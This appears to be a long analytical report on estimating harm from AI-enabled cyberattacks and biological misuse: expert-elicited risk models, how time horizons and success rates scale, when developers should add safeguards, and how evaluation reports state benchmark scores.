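The researchers estimated the baseline from crime statistics, past incidents and expert review. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch large errors, but they may still accept smaller ones when they start from somebody else's figures.

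The fifth step is the hardest, because no data connect benchmark scores to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs. The researchers therefore asked experts to estimate each factor. They took about five tasks of increasing difficulty and asked what the factor's value would be if a given task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave final estimates.

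This work is slow, since one scenario can require 50 estimates from each person. Of the 43 cyber security specialists the researchers approached, nine took part, and they covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

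In the final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single number.

Simply multiplying the best guesses would give a misleading answer. Suppose a quantity could lie anywhere from 1 to 20, with a best guess of 2. For the kind of distribution that Murray and colleagues fitted to quantities, the average is

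(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

which comes to 4.8. With three such quantities (actors, attempts and damage), the best guesses multiply to 8, but the averages multiply to 113. The expected harm can therefore depend more on how high the experts think a factor might go than on what they think most likely.

### The weakest step sets the limit

If an attack needs every one of n steps to succeed, its chance of success is

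P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. The table applies this product rule to an attack with six steps.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| All six at 90% | 53% |
| Five at 90%, one at 10% | 5.9% |
| Four at 90%, one at 100%, one at 10% | 6.6% |
| Five at 100%, one at 10% | 10% |
| Five at 90%, one at 50% | 30% |

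Suppose an attack requires six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The attacker has a 53% chance of completing all six. If the chance of success on one step falls to 10%, the total drops to about 6%. Perfecting one of the other steps then barely raises the total, and perfecting all five raises it only to 10%. Raising the weak step to 50% instead multiplies the total by five, to about 30%.

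An average score can hide how much the weakest step limits an attack. A model that raises the five strong steps to 100% averages 85% across the six, while one that only raises the weak step to 50% averages 83%. The second model scores slightly lower on a benchmark that weights the steps equally, but it makes the attack three times as likely to succeed as the first model does.

Uncertainty about the weak step also affects the estimate most. If that step's success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the chance of completing the attack ranges from 3% to 12%. If the success rate of one of the strong steps could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, the chance of completing the attack ranges only from 5.2% to 6.6%. Evaluators with money for one more test should usually spend it on the step they suspect is weakest.

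Murray and colleagues used the same logic to save their experts' time, and didn't ask how AI would change steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Perfecting any one of those steps would raise an attack's overall chance of success by less than a fifth, but perfecting several could raise it much more. An attack with six steps that each succeed 85% of the time succeeds 38% of the time, so perfecting all six would make it 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

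### When the factors move together

The product rule is exact only if each step's probability is the chance of success for attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. Multiplying the average success rates of all attackers can give a different answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of six steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 50% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 70%, which gives 12% when multiplied across six steps. The true overall success rate is 27%, because most attackers who get past the first few steps are skilled.

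AI produces the same kind of link, since a model that is good at one step is often good at the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". The paper explains that modellers do this because ten parameters form 45 pairs, and they would otherwise have to estimate how each pair moves together.

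The SaferAI method accounts for some of the ways its inputs depend on each other. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has a given benchmark score. The simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so it doesn't mix a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates with those of others. But it doesn't link the number of actors to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues say one would expect more people to try an attack that works more often. Leaving out that link can make the estimate of harm too low.

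New defences would tend to reduce harm, but the nine cyber models leave them out, on the argument that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore stays the same even if a company doubles its security spending.

Leaving out alternative routes causes a further error. An attacker with three ways past an obstacle, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 27% chance of getting past it if the routes are independent. A model that includes only one route gives 10%, which may be about right if a single defence blocks all three. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give an estimate that is too high or too low, depending on how the attack works, so there is no standard correction.

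### What the nine scenarios showed

When the researchers ran the simulations in October 2025, the best models they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level of ability, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase.

Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder these skilled operations. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example above, narrowing the range from 1–20 to 1–4 cuts the average from 4.8 to 2.2 even though the best guess is still 2. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

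None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. The most important factor in one scenario could be irrelevant in another, although the number of attempts per actor was never the most important. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse. If these findings are right, an evaluator who measures only the chance of success will miss much of the added harm in some scenarios and little in others, and cannot tell which from the test itself.

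The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. Because the panel had nine members, each of these two experts supplied a ninth of the simulated values.

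On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Two quantities that are each 70% lower are enough to produce such a gap, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09.

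Because the simulated experts supplied eight of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues think that all of those results may be too low. It is also possible that the human estimates were too high, as there is no true value to compare either group with. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve everything a weaker one could and more, a mistake that can be detected without outside data. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models making the estimates are built in the same way as the models being assessed and may share their blind spots. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate such simulated panels before using them in a risk model.

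### Checking the estimates against real losses

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, soon became too easy to be useful. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reused the method in July 2026 but replaced Cybench with completed runs of "The Last Ones", because the best models were scoring about 93% on Cybench. By December, OpenAI's Astra models were solving a harder range every time. SaferAI had also estimated the expected harm from an AI that solves everything on both original benchmarks, and it was significantly higher than at the 2025 level.

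The calculation also needs a figure for actual losses, which is no more certain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most losses are never reported to the FBI and the larger estimate includes spending on defence. Still, a modeller who starts from the FBI figure will get a dollar estimate about 30 times lower for the same relative effect of AI.

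The baseline is so uncertain that losses could double and comparing two estimates made in different ways would not prove it. As a fairer test, Murray and colleagues propose checking a model's predictions against yearly estimates made by one consistent method. If the model predicts a tenfold rise and the estimates show no change, the model is probably wrong. One of their scenarios predicts that each gang will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a common type once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they think security companies would notice the increase. They also hope to register predictions before uplift trials report their results. Even a correct prediction would leave some doubt about the cause, because AI and attackers' habits are changing at the same time.

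Nobody has yet validated such a model against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood insurance, where actuaries can check their models against records of past floods. The catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing the experts' estimates for a single factor with the result of a randomized trial.

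Other researchers ask experts to estimate total harm directly. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, experts considered what would happen if one AI capability became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on cybercrime losses and other harms, often under specified scenarios of AI progress. Asking for a total avoids multiplying factors that aren't independent, but the experts must then combine the factors in their heads, and nobody can see which factor they disagree about.

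### Where the method runs out: biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological misuse and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. Cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to correct a bad estimate. But there have been effectively no attempts at a sophisticated biological attack, so nobody has observed how often the full sequence of steps succeeds or how much damage it causes. Experts can estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, but they have no record of past attacks to test those estimates against.

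Anterola and colleagues warn against relying too much on the product rule, which seems reassuring because AI helps most with information and the practical steps remain hard. Some stages can be completed in several ways, so treating each as a single difficult step underestimates the overall chance of success. Automation may also weaken the practical barriers over time.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to convert a test result into an estimate of harm, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It uses a hypothetical result, so the method doesn't require knowing what AI can do. For example, it supposes a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science undergraduates able to carry out a dangerous laboratory task, then estimates how much the risk of an attack would grow.

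This kind of conversion lets researchers see how far real results are from the hypothetical one. In Active Site's trial, a ten-point rise in completion of the core tasks was just outside the 95% interval, which ended at +7. Researchers can learn little about today's risk from this comparison, because the trial's models are now out of date and its tasks were only stand-ins, but they can use it to identify which measurement to repeat.

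### Is an uncertain number better than none?

Supporters of these models argue that a developer that only measures ability can't say how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Numbers also make disagreements visible. Two experts may both believe that AI will triple the harm from ransomware, one because three times as many gangs will form and the other because attacks will succeed three times as often. The first should want more policing and the second better security software, but neither would discover this if both had only written that AI "significantly" increases the risk, a claim that is also very hard to prove wrong.

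A dollar estimate of harm looks like a measurement even when most of its inputs are opinions. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the values for each type of attack so that the products added up to $500 billion, which makes the split between types an assumption. Jackson and colleagues argue that adding detail can make this problem worse, because a more detailed model needs more inputs that nobody can estimate well. They also point out that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total may be only a lower bound.

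Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A thousand incidents a year costing $100,000 each and a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster both come to $100 million a year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates harm when rare disasters make up much of the total, since experts find extreme cases hard to judge. They recommend modelling rare disasters separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

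*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives no estimate of harm when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or when experts can't agree. The estimate for global cybercrime would pass that test, since its interval spans a factor of ten. An estimate of the harm added by AI might not, because the human and simulated panels already differed by more than a factor of ten in places, and the uncertainty in the baseline adds to that.

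Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, prefer to run different models of harm side by side. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same defence as most effective at reducing it. That shared result is useful even if both estimates are wrong.

Murray and colleagues similarly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help with comparisons, such as which defences to fund first. That is reasonable for the small-company ransomware scenario, where nine people debated the inputs. Comparisons between scenarios are riskier because they rest mainly on simulated experts. The narrow ranges those experts gave helped turn an estimated increase in harm into a decrease, and such an error changes the ranking of scenarios as well as the totals.

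## Should developers act on a first success or wait for reliable ones?

When a model completes a dangerous task for the first time, its developer can strengthen safeguards at once or wait to see whether the model becomes reliable. Waiting does little harm if reliability is years away, but if the next release is reliable, a developer that waited will not have stronger safeguards ready.

### How quickly occasional success becomes routine

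Evaluators track this progress with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs rather than how long the model runs. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The human times come mainly from skilled contractors who were new to the task, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

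In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its self-contained cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

Progress soon outpaced even the faster estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per run. At the estimated rate, models would have needed nearly two years to reach eight hours. About seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours under the same cap. The size of the jump is uncertain because there are so few of these tasks and few people have been timed on them.

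Other estimates of the doubling time before Mythos Preview are similar. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the doubling time for cyber tasks since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

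Some doublings are harder than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes falls within the easier range. If the same is true of cyber tasks, progress should have slowed after that point, but Mythos Preview's results show no sign of this.

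METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic.

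### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one horizon to another. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

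success rate = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 × T₅₀

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord estimated that models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after.

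The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of one quarter, while the formula predicts one third, but Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error.

Mythos Preview fits the formula less well. Its reported 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours, but the reported figure is only a little over 3. Both reported numbers are uncertain, because METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours and the 80% figure comes second-hand from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If the true 50% horizon were 10 hours, the formula would give an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, in line with the reported figure.

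If both figures are right, Mythos Preview fails more often on medium-length tasks than the half-life model predicts. It succeeds on about 80% of three-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 88%.

Ord had already dropped the constant failure rate by then. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that models seem less likely to fail the further they get. The revised formula has one more number, k:

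success rate = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6, which would give Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, while a k of about 0.68 would give 3 hours.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if models don't get steadier as they work. Suppose a model has a half-life of 150 hours on half of all tasks and 4.2 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task. With the type of curve METR fits, this explanation is possible whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Mythos Preview meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its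 50% horizon.

Repeated runs suggest that whether a model succeeds depends heavily on the task. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

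A 50% horizon of 16 hours is an average, so some 16-hour attacks can work much more often than others. In the invented mix above, the model would succeed at 93% of the easier 16-hour tasks and 7% of the harder ones. If a developer waits for the average to reach 80% before acting, some attacks may already work nearly every time.

### How long a developer has

These formulas give a rough estimate of the time between a first success and reliable success. The table starts with tasks that a model completes 10% of the time, which is about the rate at which one success in ten runs would be typical.

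| Doubling time | Failure rate during a task | Months from 10% to 50% | Months from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Constant (k = 1) | 14 | 27 |
| 8 months | Falling (k = 0.68) | 20 | 40 |
| 4.7 months | Constant (k = 1) | 8 | 16 |
| 4.7 months | Falling (k = 0.68) | 12 | 23 |

The mismatch in Mythos Preview's figures therefore seems good for developers, because it lengthens the wait for reliability from 16 months to 23 at the faster doubling time. But these waits are averages over many tasks of the same length, and a developer usually cares about a particular task. Zhao converts another group's results from repeated runs into a k of about 1.6 for individual tasks. With that value, the success rate on a single task would rise from 10% to 80% in about 10 months.

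That calculation depends on strong assumptions. Zhao tested one of them, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task, and found that it didn't hold. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps the two versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. This is a reason for caution about any success on an isolated step of an attack, since the model may do worse on that step during a full operation.

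Releases can also skip the period of occasional success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, and the next model AISI reported on, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. OpenAI may have had versions in between that solved it sometimes, but outsiders didn't see them.

Waiting for near-perfect reliability makes even less sense, because nobody can measure it well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes under the half-life model but about 2 minutes with a k of 0.68.

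### What safety policies count as enough

Developers' safety policies are supposed to settle this question in advance by setting capability thresholds. The table shows what some of these thresholds specify in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the versions dated in the first column.

| Threshold | Actor | Cost | Scale |
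|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical to nuclear weapons (May 2025) | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI "High", biology and chemistry (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI "High", cyber (April 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (February 2025) | Not stated | Cut at least tenfold | High-impact attacks |
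| Anthropic, AI research (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Progress at twice the earlier pace |

None of them states how often a model has to succeed. Google DeepMind's came closest, because it referred to a tenfold cut in the cost of a successful attack, which nobody can calculate without a success rate. If an attack costs $2,500 with a human expert, a model that costs $50 a run has to succeed at least 20% of the time to cut that cost tenfold. Google DeepMind dropped the tenfold figure in its September 2025 version, which refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale. That standard is closer to what matters but much harder to test.

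Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers actor, cost and scale earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with tools from about 2021 and without frontier AI. The fixed date helps because gradual increases in danger can be missed if each model is compared only with the one before.

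But a company applies this criterion to a whole category of danger. Once OpenAI has decided to track cyberattacks, its criterion sets no maximum cost or minimum reliability for a particular model. People must judge whether three successes in ten runs "remove a bottleneck", and two careful teams could disagree. Quantified risk estimates would make that judgement explicit, but they would rely on many uncertain inputs.

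Anthropic's threshold for AI research works differently, because a forecast is enough to cross it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A misuse threshold could also cover expected capabilities, and a first success would then be relevant as evidence of what the next model will be able to do.

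### Two times Anthropic acted early

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. These included filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed its weapons threshold, as it had been able to do for previous models, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, didn't get the extra protections.

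This reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer acts unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, so an ambiguous result leads to more safeguards.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether the decision was right. Active Site's laboratory trial, which began the next month, suggests that an unfiltered model in 2025 did not make a typical novice much more dangerous. But the trial could not rule out a moderate effect, and Anthropic would have had to wait until at least the end of the summer for its results. The models of 2026 no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back. The filters may have been early for Opus 4, but they were already in use when the models' advice improved.

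The second decision was the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic had better evidence this time, because Mythos Preview was measurably ahead of the trend in building exploits and AISI had seen it take over a simulated network three times. The delay still gave defenders only about two months. That is long enough for an organisation that installs patches within 30 days to deal with flaws found in the first few weeks, but not for one that takes about three months. Anthropic could not have extended that time much by acting alone, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which was only about four months behind in exploit development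 on Epoch AI's central estimates.

We can't tell how many attacks the restriction prevented. But Anthropic lifted it after two months, which shows that developers can act on early evidence without withholding a model permanently.

### Acting early and waiting

The most practical reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose good ones take six months, and models go from 10% to 50% success on a task in eight. A developer that starts at the first success finishes two months before models reach 50%, while one that starts at 50% finishes six months after. A company that controls access to its model can delay the release until the safeguards are ready, but it can't delay its competitors or the downloadable models that follow some months behind, so software owners need the warning as much as the company's safety team does.

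Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so for a downloadable model the first success may be the last chance to act. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten safeguards later, so a first success gives it less reason to delay. But it must notice misuse in time, and a staged release helps only if the stages are long enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company planned to expand access from a limited set of organisations to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". That is long enough to catch a faulty filter, but probably too short to learn how criminals would use the model.

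The decision also depends on how the cost of early safeguards compares with the damage they could prevent. In a hypothetical case, if safeguards cost a developer $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the threat is real, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds 5%. The developer should therefore act even if nine in ten alarms are false. If the safeguards would stop only half the damage, the break-even chance rises to 10%.

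This reasoning can justify almost any restriction. If the assumed damage is a trillion dollars, a 1 in 20,000 chance of it is enough to restrict a model over a single success that may have been a fluke. Developers should still consider large losses, but they should have to explain why the probability is higher than 1 in 20,000 by naming an actor and a path to harm.

Restricting a model can also reduce safety, because the same model that helps an intruder helps the people who protect hospitals and power companies. Giving trusted defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, preserves part of that benefit, but it favours large organisations. A small software project or a town council is unlikely to get early access, and may be an easier target.

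Repeated false alarms also make people take later warnings less seriously, even true ones. If a company announces a dangerous capability with every release and no harm follows, its safeguards may have worked, but it has no good way to prove that. It can limit the loss of trust by saying in advance what evidence would lead it to relax the restriction.

A first success on a benchmark may also be weak evidence of how AI performs in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about two years if horizons double every 4.7 months, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. On this view, a developer that acts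 on a benchmark success acts years too soon.

That argument for waiting is weaker for attackers because, unlike a researcher at OpenAI who has to finish the messy task on the day's list, a criminal can pick the targets the model handles well and drop the rest. The comparison is therefore better evidence about one hard target than about thousands of easy ones. Naam's extrapolated horizons also come from converting scores on a different index, not from METR's measurements.

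How long a developer should wait also depends on how quickly it can get better evidence, and that takes longer in biology than in cyber. Another hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and copies of the model running in parallel could finish them within days. A developer that sees a first cyber success therefore has little excuse for assuming the model is a reliable attacker, or for releasing it without checking. It can restrict access for the week or two that the extra runs take, then base its longer-term decision on the success rate. In biology, Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, plus time for planning and analysis, and still gave no clear answer. A developer that waits for evidence of reliability there might release several new models before getting it, so the better default is Anthropic's May 2025 rule of adding safeguards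 when the danger can't be ruled out.

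## What should an evaluation report say about scaling up?

A developer that sees a first success can run more tests before deciding what to do. Hospitals, software companies and governments usually have to decide based on what the developer or a testing institute publishes, which is often a single score.

### One score, several meanings

For its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and recorded in an appendix how each publisher counted success. AISI reports the share of single runs that succeed (pass@1). Anthropic's results on SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), are pass@8, which means that at least one success in eight runs counts as a success. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its hardest capture-the-flag tasks and pass@16 for its 15 internal cyber ranges.

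The table shows what a reported score of 80% would mean under each measure if every task were equally hard, the runs were independent and each run cost $10.

| Measure behind the 80% | Success rate in a single run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | $12.50 |
| pass@8 | 18% | $55 |
| pass@12 | 13% | $80 |
| pass@16 | 10% | $104 |

Readers can't use this table to convert real scores from one measure to another, because real tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 80% on all four measures. A pass@16 score of 80% could therefore come from a model that solves each task about one time in ten, or from one that solves most of the tasks every time.

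For each of its cyber ranges, OpenAI reports only whether any of the 16 runs succeeded. A pass could therefore mean one success or sixteen, which at $50 a run is the difference between $800 and $50 per success. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores are also ambiguous, because the company makes 16 runs but reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If that means the 12 most successful runs, one success among the 16 is enough to pass, and the measure is really pass@16.

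Publishers also calculate success rates from different totals. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, come to 17%. But the benchmark's builders estimated that only 60–70% of those flaws allow the attack at all, so Epoch AI divides by 65% of the total, which gives 27%. The 17% figure is better for estimating how many flaws an attacker could use, and the 27% figure is better for judging how much the model could still improve. OpenAI tests models on only 34 of the 40 vulnerable web applications in CVE-Bench, without giving them a description of the flaw or the source code. XBOW, a security company, published odds instead of success rates, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm any further details of its test.

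Even scores from the same company may not be comparable over time. OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set-up between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI had to treat the results from before and after the change as two separate benchmarks.

One of the benchmarks, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, does allow comparison between companies, as Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI. It measures the share of runs that complete a whole attack. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none.

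### What existing guidance covers

Guidance on paths to harm and guidance on measurement mostly come from different places. CSIS concentrates on the path to harm, and lists six things to measure:

- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise required
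- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability could help defenders.

An evaluator could cover all six without stating how many runs succeeded.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, comes closest to the calculation of expected harm. NIST asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat model, taking into account the tools the actor already has, the physical barriers, and how many malicious actors there may be. None of the other guidance discussed here asks for the number of actors. NIST also suggests comparing earlier risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released. If developers published those comparisons, readers could learn whose predictions to trust.

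AISI recommends disclosing the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. The most detailed rules are in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which has 28 criteria, each with a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. For full credit, evaluators must report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the resource limits, and state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion and whether they had registered this beforehand.

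STREAM also requires a statement about how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if people will be able to download the model. This matters for scale because users keep building better tools for a model after its release. A developer that reports only test-day performance leaves out most of the period in which people will use the model.

STREAM covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but says it could probably be extended to cyber security fairly easily. It grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a candid description of a poor evaluation.

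There is less guidance for AI agents, although an agent's first complete attack is the kind of result that makes headlines. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document in July that covers neither agent evaluations nor how to interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including a NIST draft on automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their findings on agent reliability.

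### Which of it is binding

Developers don't have to follow the recommendations from CSIS and AISI, the STREAM standard, or NIST's guidelines on misuse. STREAM is still in its first version, and the NIST guidelines are a second draft from January 2025.

The EU comes closer to imposing a legal duty. Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories prepare a model report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that chapter, has sections on what such a report contains and how to update it. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other means. The Act's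 rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, explains that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require leading developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. Developers can use a model internally long before the public can. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

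A company can describe a risk at length, as these laws require, without giving readers enough information to work out a success rate or a price.

### The items in one table

The table below combines the guidance with the factors that the earlier evidence on reliability, cost and defences showed were important. The EU's model report covers a model as a whole, so the last column draws only on the four texts that deal with particular tests or threats. "None" means that none of the four includes the item in its general recommendations.

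| Item | What to state | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
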